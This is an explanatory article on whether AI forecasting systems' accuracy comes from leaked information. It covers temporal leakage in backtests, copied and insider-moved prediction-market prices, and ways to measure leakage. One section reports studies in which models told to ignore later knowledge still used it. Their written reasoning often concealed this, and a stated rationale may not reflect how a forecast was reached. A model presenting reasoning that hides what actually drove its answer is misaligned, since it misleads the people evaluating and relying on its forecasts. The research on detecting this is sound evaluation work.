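# Should AI forecasting systems be trusted when their accuracy comes from leaked information?

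## What does it mean for an AI forecast to rest on leaked information?

An AI forecaster uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probability of future events. A user asks a question such as "Will the US strike Iran by February 28?" and gets a probability, perhaps 20%, usually with reasons and a list of sources. AI forecasters are compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions.

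The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters on the institute's public test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals beat the ten best AI entrants, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. People rely on AI forecasters because they answer in minutes for a few dollars, while a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

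Some of an AI forecasting system's accuracy may come from leaked information rather than good judgment. Knowing how the system turns a question into a forecast helps explain how this can happen.

### From a question to a probability

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes a typical session with a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch. He asked it how likely the rate of colds in the US was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents, which are separate runs of the model that each do part of the research. After five minutes and $8, it returned 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%.

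In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI forecasting system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater works. Like all such systems, it starts from a question with a clear answer. Good question writers attach a rule naming the source that will settle the question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of whether UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, which the Office for National Statistics' first estimate decides.

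A language model learns from a fixed body of text. Its developer states a training cutoff, the date after which that text should contain nothing (May 31, 2024, for OpenAI's o3 model), so a forecasting system has to search for anything newer. In the Bridgewater system, the model writes a query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, until it settles on a probability.

Runs on the same question can produce different forecasts because one misses an important article, another starts from the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind usually happen), and language models produce text with some randomness. So several runs research the question separately, and the system combines their answers. A simple average was hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average.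 A "supervisor" run with a narrower job did work. It looks for the points on which the other runs differ and makes a few more searches to settle them. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether company takeovers will go through, simply takes the median of five forecasts.

The Bridgewater system's last step is an arithmetic correction that moves its forecasts away from 50%. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so an event that deserves 85% may get 60%. The system corrects for this with a standard method called Platt scaling. Squaring the odds is a simple correction of the same kind. A forecast of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, which become 9 to 4, or 69%. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94%.

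Of these steps, search probably deserves the most attention. Wang and colleagues ran eight recent models with and without it. Search improved the accuracy of all eight, and the models that read more pages generally gained more. So an AI forecaster depends heavily on the text it can reach, but its final number doesn't show which pages influenced it. This makes it easy to lose the information's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it reached the forecast.

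### Prices as probabilities

A search can easily turn up a price from a prediction market. On these exchanges, such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. In an example from Muir's *Did White House insiders bet on the Iran war*, "Yes" trades at $0.20, which implies a chance of about 20%.

A prediction market's price reflects traders' estimate of an event's probability because anyone who disagrees with the price can make money by trading. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens, a trader who puts the chance at 30% values it at 30 cents and expects to gain 10 cents on each one bought at 20. Buying by such traders raises the price, and selling by those who think 20% is too high lowers it, until the two balance. Fees and thin trading make the price a slightly less accurate measure of traders' estimate.

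News moves prediction market prices quickly. Alur and colleagues give the example of a contract on whether Grok 4, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would be released before the end of 2025. On June 27, Musk announced a release just after July 4, and the probability implied by the contract's price jumped to between 95% and 99%. But prices also reflect unpublished information that traders have, however they got it.

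### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave 20% to a US strike on Iran by February 28, 2026, which happened, 90% to an election result that also happened, and 30% to an interest rate cut that did not. The gaps are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and their squares, 0.64, 0.01 and 0.09, average about 0.247. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but did only slightly better than that, because squaring gives large misses more weight.

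Squaring the error also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest, and therefore best, only when p equals q.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, converts the Brier score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, puts the typical superforecaster at 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems at 68.8. He explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to a set of events that all happened and a 31.1% chance to a set that all failed to happen. Harford adds that the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is not exact, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different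 ones today. ForecastBench uses a statistical adjustment to account for the difference.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which it gives 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose someone answers ten questions with 30% each, and three of the ten events happen. They are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Someone else gives 90% to the three events that happened and 10% to the seven that did not. Their Brier score is 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, but their calibration is slightly off because the "90%" events happened every time and the "10%" events never did. Calibration measures whether a reader can take a stated probability at face value, but it is a poor guide to how well the forecaster can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

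### One question, three leaks

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel struck Iran. Polymarket had a contract titled "US strikes Iran by February 28?", which is a convenient test case because a forecast on it can go wrong in three different ways.

**A leaked outcome.** Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher asks an AI forecaster what probability it would have given, on February 20, to a strike that has since happened. This is a backtest, a test on events already decided. Backtests are popular because nobody has to wait for the outcome. The system may use only what was public on the chosen date, but this rule is hard to enforce. The search engine returns a page dated February 18 that has since been updated and now links to coverage of the strike, and the system answers 98%.

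Wang and colleagues built their test around the danger that an old web address can show new content. Alur and colleagues give a stock market example. A system with a cutoff of July 2024 has to forecast whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. It searches for something harmless like "Google stock price analysis" and gets an article reporting that the price passed $190, even though the search tool had instructions to return nothing later than July. A model can also learn the outcome without any search if its training data runs past the event.

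This problem is called temporal leakage. On the Iran question, it lowers the Brier score from 0.64, for a 20% forecast made without the leak, to 0.0004. Such leaks improve scores most when the outcome is surprising, because forecasters without the leaked information score worst on those questions. The leak is only a testing error, since the page was public and nobody betrayed a confidence. It misleads readers who take the score as evidence that the system predicted the outcome when it had looked it up.

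**A copied price.** A live test, on events still undecided when the forecast is made, closes off the first problem completely. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, draw up their questions ten days before forecasts are due and send them to the AI teams 24 hours before, so no page anywhere can contain an outcome. But many of the questions come from prediction markets, and the question that reaches the system can include the current market price. (ForecastBench calls this shown price the freeze value.)

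Suppose a live test had asked about Iran when the market contract stood at 17%, and the system had read that price and answered 17%. It would have done badly on this question, as the market did. If it copied the price on hundreds of questions, it would do exactly as well as the market, which is very well, without having worked anything out. This is a leak only in a loose sense, since the price is public, but a score that should measure the system's own judgment would instead measure other people's.

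Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 scored worse than the price they were shown. Each of them would have scored better by copying that price.

Copying a prediction market's price breaks no rule, and it may even be sensible for a user who just wants the best available number. The issue is who deserves credit for the accuracy. This matters in practice when someone uses the score to predict how well the system will do on questions that no market covers, an inference that Alur and colleagues specifically warn against. When they tested systems without showing them a market price, they blocked the largest prediction markets' websites, because a system with a search tool could otherwise look up the price itself.

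**An insider's price.** Now suppose an officer who has seen the strike plan buys every "Yes" contract on offer, starting at 10 cents, until the price reaches 40 cents. An AI forecaster finds the price, or a news story about its sudden rise, and raises its forecast from 10% to 40%. Its Brier score on the question improves from 0.81 to 0.36.

The test is sound this time, since the event was still open and the forecast really did improve. But it improved because the officer used a confidential plan in breach of a duty to the government, which makes the plan misappropriated information. Something similar may have happened with the real contract. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by the law professors Mitts and Ofir, reports that six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million on it. They argue that a soldier who trades on classified plans wrongs the government, and that the profits come from ordinary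 traders who had no such access.

This is only a possible wrong, because trading data alone cannot exclude coincidence or a hedge against some other position, as Mitts and Ofir concede. Informed trading, which means trading by people who know more than the market, also includes plenty of honest work. A hobbyist who follows military tanker aircraft on public flight trackers could push the price from 10 cents to 40 just as the officer did, and an AI forecaster that reads the price could not tell the two apart. If the trader is a real insider like the officer, the breach is the trader's. It is harder to say whether any of the blame passes to the people who run the AI forecaster, or who act on its answer without knowing where it came from.

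### Three things "trust" can mean

Someone who asks whether to trust an AI forecaster could be asking whether its score measures skill, whether it will stay accurate on new questions after the test, or whether anyone may legitimately use the information behind its forecasts. No score is relevant to the third question.

Real forecasting skill does not guarantee that a system's accuracy will last, though people understandably confuse the two because a good record seems to be evidence of both. A reader of Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets probabilities from three AI companies beside those of human experts, mostly needs the accuracy to last. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier on conditional questions (if the Democrats win the next election, how likely is a stock market crash?),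 they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They did worse because the questions were of a different kind, not because of a leak.

A system can also stay accurate without skill. One that copies market prices will remain accurate wherever there is a busy market, but it can't help with questions that nobody trades. A leaked outcome is worse because it doesn't help predict any event that is still undecided, though it raises no problem of legitimacy.

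A forecast based on a market price that insiders have moved is an awkward case. Its accuracy is real and may well last as long as insiders keep trading, which depends on exchanges and prosecutors rather than on the AI system. A user could check the forecaster's record for years and find it excellent without learning whether anyone had the right to use the information.

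## How do answers leak into tests on past events?

In a backtest, an AI forecaster has to answer questions about past events as if it were some earlier date. But researchers choose the questions after the events, the search engine runs today's software on today's web, and the model may have learned from articles that report the outcome. Any of these can give the forecaster the answer, and the researchers may not notice, because leaked answers raise the score just as good forecasting would.

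### Questions that give away their own answers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how a question can leak its answer, using the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which was a reasonable question in 2021. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include the question only if the Queen had already died, because otherwise there would be no outcome to score against. A forecaster that works out when the test is taking place can therefore answer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

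Answers can leak through the choice of questions, because researchers keep questions that already have an answer and drop those still open. If a question has a distant deadline, often only one of the two answers can arrive early. For example, a dataset by Halawi and colleagues covers questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have arrived until 2036, so the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset consists of questions settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of a newer dataset by Tao and colleagues is trivial to forecast for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this leak by using only questions for which either answer could be known by the time of the test.

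Questions written after the event are more likely to give away the answer. Some researchers have a language model write them from news articles, which easily produces thousands. But the news mostly reports things that happened. For example, Paleka and colleagues cite a question, from a dataset by Dai and colleagues, about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October, so the question's existence is strong evidence that the answer is "yes".

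To test how much a question's wording reveals its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions from this dataset. The model was built well before the events and had no articles to read. On yes-or-no questions, balanced so that guessing would get 50%, it was right more than 80% of the time. The same method got only 55% on questions from Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities without trading, and 59% on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Most of those questions were written before the event, by people who didn't yet know the answer.

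Generating questions from news articles also leaves out some questions that a real forecaster would have faced. A company that shuts down early in the year soon drops out of the news, so a test built from articles will rarely include a question about its revenue that autumn. Someone forecasting a year earlier might well have had to answer that question, and would probably have got it wrong.

### Old dates on new pages

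Researchers usually rely on the search engine's date filter, such as Google's "before:" command, to hide everything published after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works.

The researchers took 393 settled questions from Metaculus tournaments and set each question's cutoff at the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question, and the researchers downloaded about 100 of the pages Google returned for each question, 38,879 in all. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions, and collected 34,454 pages. About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cutoff.

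Much of that information was harmless, so they graded each page from 0 to 4. Their grading guide uses the example of whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024. A page with nothing relevant from after the cutoff scores 0. News that the treaty's secretariat has renamed a working group is on topic but useless, so it scores 1. News that X has joined a related initiative is a weak hint and scores 2. A ratification bill in X's parliament is a major hint and scores 3. An official register that settles the matter for both countries scores 4.

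| Most serious leak found for a question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| At least on the topic (1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least a major hint (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b graded the pages. As a check, two people graded 134 of them, and the model gave the same grade as they did 76% of the time (counting 0 and 1 as one grade, since neither helps a forecaster). Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The model was fairly reliable at spotting pages that gave the answer outright, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. Errors at this rate could shift the percentages somewhat, but they could hardly make a working filter appear to let the answer through for two questions in five.

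El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter. In the simplest, someone updates the page after publishing it. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile launches because its owners had first published it in 2017, though they had since added launches up to 2023. Google also returned an article from 2016. Its text contained no later information, but the site had added a list of related articles beside it, and one of them reported a launch in December 2023.

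A page's stated date can also be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether the alliance would gain a member. A researcher who checked the filter's results against the dates on the pages would have missed this page too.

Fourth, a page can reveal an answer by what it leaves out. One question from October 2021 was whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline included no war, so a forecaster could infer that there hadn't been one. This kind of leak is hard to remove automatically because no single sentence on the page gives the answer.

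The researchers then measured how much such pages improve a forecast. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the training cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, which this time acted as the forecaster. With no pages, it had a Brier score of 0.244. With an average of 73.5 clean pages per question, it scored 0.242, barely better than that or the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With only the pages graded 3 or 4, fewer than five per question, its score improved to 0.108, so nearly all the benefit of search in this experiment came from the leaks.

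This result is close to a worst case, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model read the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would accompany them in a normal backtest. If the same improvement of 0.134 applied only to the 41% of questions for which Google returned the answer, the average Brier score would still improve by about 0.055. Search can also improve forecasts without leaks, as Wang and colleagues found with newer models, so the failure of clean pages to help may be due more to gpt-oss-120b than to search.

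Leaks build up over time. For questions with a 2021 cutoff, 46% of the pages Google returned contained information from after that date, compared with 27% for questions with a 2025 cutoff. Testing on recent questions reduces the problem, but many pages could still reveal the outcome.

### Rankings that reflect later events

Even if a researcher removed every page containing later information, the search engine would still rank the remaining pages with software built after the events. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which most people outside the field heard of only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong link to American politics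 until the 2021 Capitol riot.

Such results could be a coincidence, so Paleka and colleagues also compared searches for two dates. A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. One might expect this from a search engine that had since processed millions of searches about Hamas's attack on Israel on that day in 2023. A search for "June 18" returned nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. The contrast suggests that recent events affected the first search, though they call this a strong hypothesis rather than a proven leak. They give examples but don't estimate how much the ranking changes forecasts.

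A backtest can leak useful information without stating the outcome. If a forecaster is asked about the risk of a pandemic, and the first page it finds is about a virology laboratory in Wuhan, it will focus on the right place. Deleting suspicious pages can't fix this, because the article about the laboratory really is old.

Deleting pages can also introduce bias. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later added a correction. A filter that removes the page because of the correction also removes the original prediction, which might have misled the forecaster at the time. An older or simpler ranking method would keep later events from biasing the search rankings, but the results would be worse. Some researchers search a frozen copy of the web instead.

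### What the model learned in training

Answers can leak into a backtest even when search is switched off, because the model may remember the outcome from its training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which examined 2,769 forecasts, reports substantial leakage both with unfiltered search and with ordinary prompting.

Researchers usually try to prevent leaks by testing a model only on events after its training cutoff. But developers publish that date to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may cover only the main body of training text. Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which they often collect later and can contain more recent facts.

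Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This suggests that the model had knowledge from after its stated cutoff, but the researchers acknowledge that it could have guessed the most likely day, because newspapers were already discussing a visit by Xi in October.

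Information can also leak through the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before every conversation. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump was inaugurated on January 20, 2025, although the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024. If a backtest had used the app to forecast the 2025 inauguration, the instructions would have contained the answer.

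Researchers sometimes report different training cutoffs for the same model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) lists August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) lists January 2026. A question settled in October 2025 would be a fair test if the cutoff was August, but if it was January, the model may have seen the answer in training.

A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff, since a finished model can't contain later information (unless the company updates the system prompt). Paleka and colleagues suggest that a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff may be enough in practice. Either choice leaves fewer test questions, especially for the newest models, which people most want to test.

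### Telling a model to forget

Many backtests have relied on telling the model to ignore whatever it learned after the event. If this worked, testing would be much easier, because researchers could use any past event. Three groups tested the instruction in different ways in 2026, and it failed each time.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, collected about 300 events that nobody could have predicted, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia in January 2012, so that a correct answer could only come from memory. They told a model that the current date was a week, a month or a year before the event and asked for the event's exact date, a question the model could only answer honestly by declining. They counted a leak only if the model could recall the date when asked normally, since a model can't leak something it never learned.

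Even when told to use no later information, GPT-4o gave the right date for 38% of events when the pretended date was a week before the event, and for 3.5% when it was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right date for 98% and 72%. Asking a model to check its own answer for later information usually worked better, and cut Gemini's figures to 20% and 4%. These are old models, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. But both models gave the right date more often when the pretended date was closer to the event, which is a concern for backtests because many ask about events only weeks away.

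Another task in the same study shows how a low leakage rate can mislead. The models had to predict a company's share price a year ahead, and Liu and colleagues counted any answer within 3% of the real price as a leak. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's leakage rate from 87% to 7%, but it also increased the average gap between the model's predictions and those of human analysts from $72 to $491. The model now rarely gave the right price, but it wasn't making sensible forecasts from the earlier date either.

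In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia test whether a model obeys the instruction to ignore later knowledge, without needing to know what it remembers. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the date. One gives the date as May 15, 2005, the US interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later. In the other, the date is February 2030. Both tell the model to use no knowledge of the world from after May 2002, apart from the figures provided. A model that obeyed would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be about the same.

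The test covered growth, inflation and interest rates on 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt. All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for all three quantities. Forecasts under the real and fake dates differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one. They treated the same figures as the start of a recession when dated 2008 and as a risk of inflation when dated 2030. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date because they identified a recovery from Covid.

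This doesn't show that the models used the outcome. They broke the rule by using information from after November 2005, the cutoff in that prompt, but a forecaster in November 2008 would already have known there was a financial crisis. A model might also treat 2030 differently simply because it is a strange date. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing forecasts for various future dates, and found that the differences were usually much smaller. They also ran a version with the cutoff set to the forecast date itself. In one answer from that version, Qwen3 was supposed to be forecasting from August 2008 but cited the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

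Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the instruction on ordinary forecasting questions. They gave nine models about 200 Metaculus questions settled before any of the models' training cutoffs and about 275 settled after all of them, so every model could have seen the answers to the first group but none should have seen the answers to the second. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both groups.

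The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events more deeply, which makes that knowledge harder to suppress. The older questions were about as hard as the newer ones for human forecasters on Metaculus, whose Brier scores differed by only 0.011 between the two groups. With the instruction, the gap was still 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

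Reading that reasoning can expose some of the remaining leaks but miss others. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that took place after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from. But when Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to later events, and their advantage on the older questions remained. On whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 2024, a Gemini model gave a 4% chance and explained that such ceasefires are rare within a year. That is a good argument, but a reader can't tell whether it produced the forecast or the model added it to an answer it already had.

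### Scores before and after the cutoff

If models recall outcomes, their accuracy should drop for events after their training cutoffs, which differ from model to model. Li and colleagues used this difference to compare GPT-5.1, which has a stated cutoff of September 2024, with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions settled after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. So DeepSeek's large lead on the earlier questions probably didn't come from better judgment.

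Douven found that memory can also change which models look best. He gave 15 models statements based on Manifold questions, with no search, and asked for the probability that each was true. All 11 models for which he could make the comparison were more accurate on questions settled before their cutoffs than on later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the earlier questions, but only 44% of the later ones. For some models, the comparison uses very few questions. GPT-5.2, for example, had only 27 from before its cutoff.

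The models included ten large commercial ones and five small ones that can run on a personal computer. On the full set of 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the large ones. On the 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, by Douven's dates, it was only 9% worse. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Someone choosing a model from the full results would have paid for a large advantage that mostly disappears on new questions. Both groups did poorly on these later questions, and even the large models' average forecast scored 0.312, worse than answering 50% every time. The models made these forecasts without search, which would have put them in a better position.

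The evidence is mixed. Li, Li and Cong gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, also without search, and found no sudden loss of accuracy. All four Claude models did slightly better on questions settled after June 2025 than on those settled before 2025. This comparison is flawed because three of the four have stated cutoffs later than June 2025 and could have learned some of the later outcomes.

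But the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has a stated cutoff of March 2025, and it improved too, from 0.211 to 0.183. The later questions may have been easier. Two Qwen models with cutoffs in 2023, whose training data should include none of the outcomes, improved by 0.021 and 0.030, about as much as Opus 4.1 did. If memorized outcomes had helped Opus 4.1 much on the older questions, it should have improved less than the Qwen models did.

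One possible explanation is that Polymarket has many questions on subjects such as cryptocurrency prices and individual matches, which a model may never have memorised. Li, Li and Cong did find a difference when they sorted questions by how much money people had traded on them. Before the cutoff, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded questions as on lightly traded ones, but after it they did worse on the heavily traded ones. That fits the finding that political events leak more than business ones. It also means a backtest full of famous events is likely to overstate a model's accuracy the most.

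Even a clear drop in accuracy at the training cutoff doesn't measure how much a model remembers. A model with a December cutoff knows a lot about the situation in November, including facts that a forecaster could have used at the time. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this legitimate knowledge alone can produce the same drop as leakage. Using a method meant to separate the two, they still found signs of leakage at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff.

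## Can the effect of leakage on a score be measured or prevented?

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A drop is taken to mean that the model had memorised outcomes, and steady accuracy that it hadn't. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on questions the models could not have memorised, and four of five leading models still failed it, so failing the check does not prove memorisation.

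For each model, the researchers kept only questions settled at least 30 days after its cutoff, which left between 332 and 767 questions per model. Each question had a crowd forecast from a prediction market or forecasting site, so they could compare the model's Brier score with the crowd's. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Relative to the crowd, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061.

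The likely reason is that a model's knowledge becomes outdated. Knowing who leads the polls or which bills are close to a vote helps a model predict events soon after its cutoff, but helps much less with events a year later. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, January 2026, so its questions covered only a few months. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on questions from those same months, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less, too small to distinguish from chance.

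### What scores alone cannot show

A backtest score mixes forecasting skill, legitimate knowledge of recent events and leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the last two. Let m(x, g) be a model's average Brier score on questions of difficulty x settled g days after its cutoff, with g negative for questions settled before it. Let m₀(x, g) be the score it would have got from legitimate knowledge alone, and L(x, g) the improvement that comes from leakage. Then

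m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g),

where L is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it. Researchers want to know B, the average of L over the questions settled before the cutoff, because that is how much the backtest flatters the model. The theorem states that, without further assumptions, B could be anything from 0 to the average of 1 − m over those questions. Every value in that range fits the data equally well, and adding more questions doesn't narrow it.

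The proof uses the fact that researchers observe only m. Let t be any fraction between 0 and 1, and suppose the honest score before the cutoff was m + t(1 − m). A leak that lowered the score by t(1 − m) would produce exactly the observed m, so the data can't rule out any value of t. Scores from after the cutoff don't help, because they measure honest accuracy only for later dates, and honest accuracy may change over time in any way.

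Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Leakage could explain the whole difference, or the model could have better background knowledge of the earlier period. The theorem allows leakage to have improved the earlier score by up to 0.85, which is absurd because, without the leak, the model would have to be certain and wrong every time. But even if its score without leakage were no worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, leakage could have improved it by up to 0.10, enough to reorder most rankings of AI forecasters.

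Similar accuracy before and after a model's cutoff does not rule out leakage. A model that scores 0.20 on both sides might have scored a worse 0.25 on the earlier questions without the leak.

### How much a faint memory is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome outright to benefit from a leak. Perhaps its training data included a few articles written after the event that mention the result in passing. Zhang and Stadie represent this with a weight w between 0 (no leak) and 1 (the model has memorised the answer). If H is the honest forecast and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, the model's actual forecast is

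P = (1 − w)H + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so the squared error falls from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². The gain is the difference between the two:

gain = (H − Y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (H − Y)² × w(2 − w).

If a forecast made without leakage gives 0.6 to an event that happened, w = 0.5 raises it to 0.8, halfway between 0.6 and 1. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is 75% of the reduction that complete memorisation would bring. Even w = 0.3 brings 51% of it. Because the Brier score squares errors, the first small step towards the true outcome reduces the squared error more than the last step of the same size.

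The formula also shows that leakage inflates a score more when the event was surprising. With the same w of 0.5, an honest forecast of 20% for the US strike on Iran would become 60%, and the squared error would fall from 0.64 to 0.16. This gain of 0.48 is four times as large as in the first example. So if we know only that 5% of the questions leaked, we can't tell much about how inflated the score is.

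All this assumes that a leak moves the forecast towards the truth. A garbled memory could move it away from the truth, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

### Two ways to estimate the leak

Because scores alone aren't enough, Zhang and Stadie add outside information in two ways. The first is to check for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoff, which economists call regression discontinuity. If a model's cutoff is December 1, its legitimate knowledge should be about equally useful for a question settled on November 28 and one settled on December 4, but only the first outcome could be in its training data. If accuracy without leakage changes smoothly over time, any sudden drop at the cutoff must come from leakage.

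This method measures the leak only for questions settled just before the cutoff, where it may be unusually small because the web has had little time to report the outcomes. To estimate the leak over a whole backtest, a researcher would have to guess how accuracy without the leak changed over the earlier months. The researcher also needs to know the cutoff, and developers' stated dates are approximate.

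The second method, difference-in-differences, compares the model with a clean one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test scores 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.21 after it, while the clean model goes from 0.20 to 0.22 over the same questions. The clean model's change of 0.02 measures how much harder the later questions were to forecast without leakage. The other 0.04 of the first model's 0.06 change is leakage, so its corrected score for the earlier period is 0.19.

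Without leakage, the clean model's accuracy must change over time by the same amount as the other model's, though the two don't have to be equally accurate. This is hard to arrange because a weak model may gain little from recent knowledge, which makes the stronger model's legitimate gain look like a leak. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, they got an apparent leak of 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, they found no significant leak.

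To test both the formula and the jump method on a leak of known size, the researchers made twin models from one version of Qwen3.5. They trained both further on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), mixed with invented news articles about forecasting questions. One twin's articles stated the outcomes, while the other twin got the same articles with the outcomes removed, so that it gained the background knowledge without the leak. Across 988 questions, the researchers randomly varied the number of copies of each article from zero to 64.

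The leak improved the Brier score by about 0.01 on questions with a single copy, 0.04 with 16 copies and 0.063 with 64. On questions with no articles, the twins did equally well. With 64 copies, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. It overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model had absorbed less of the answer.

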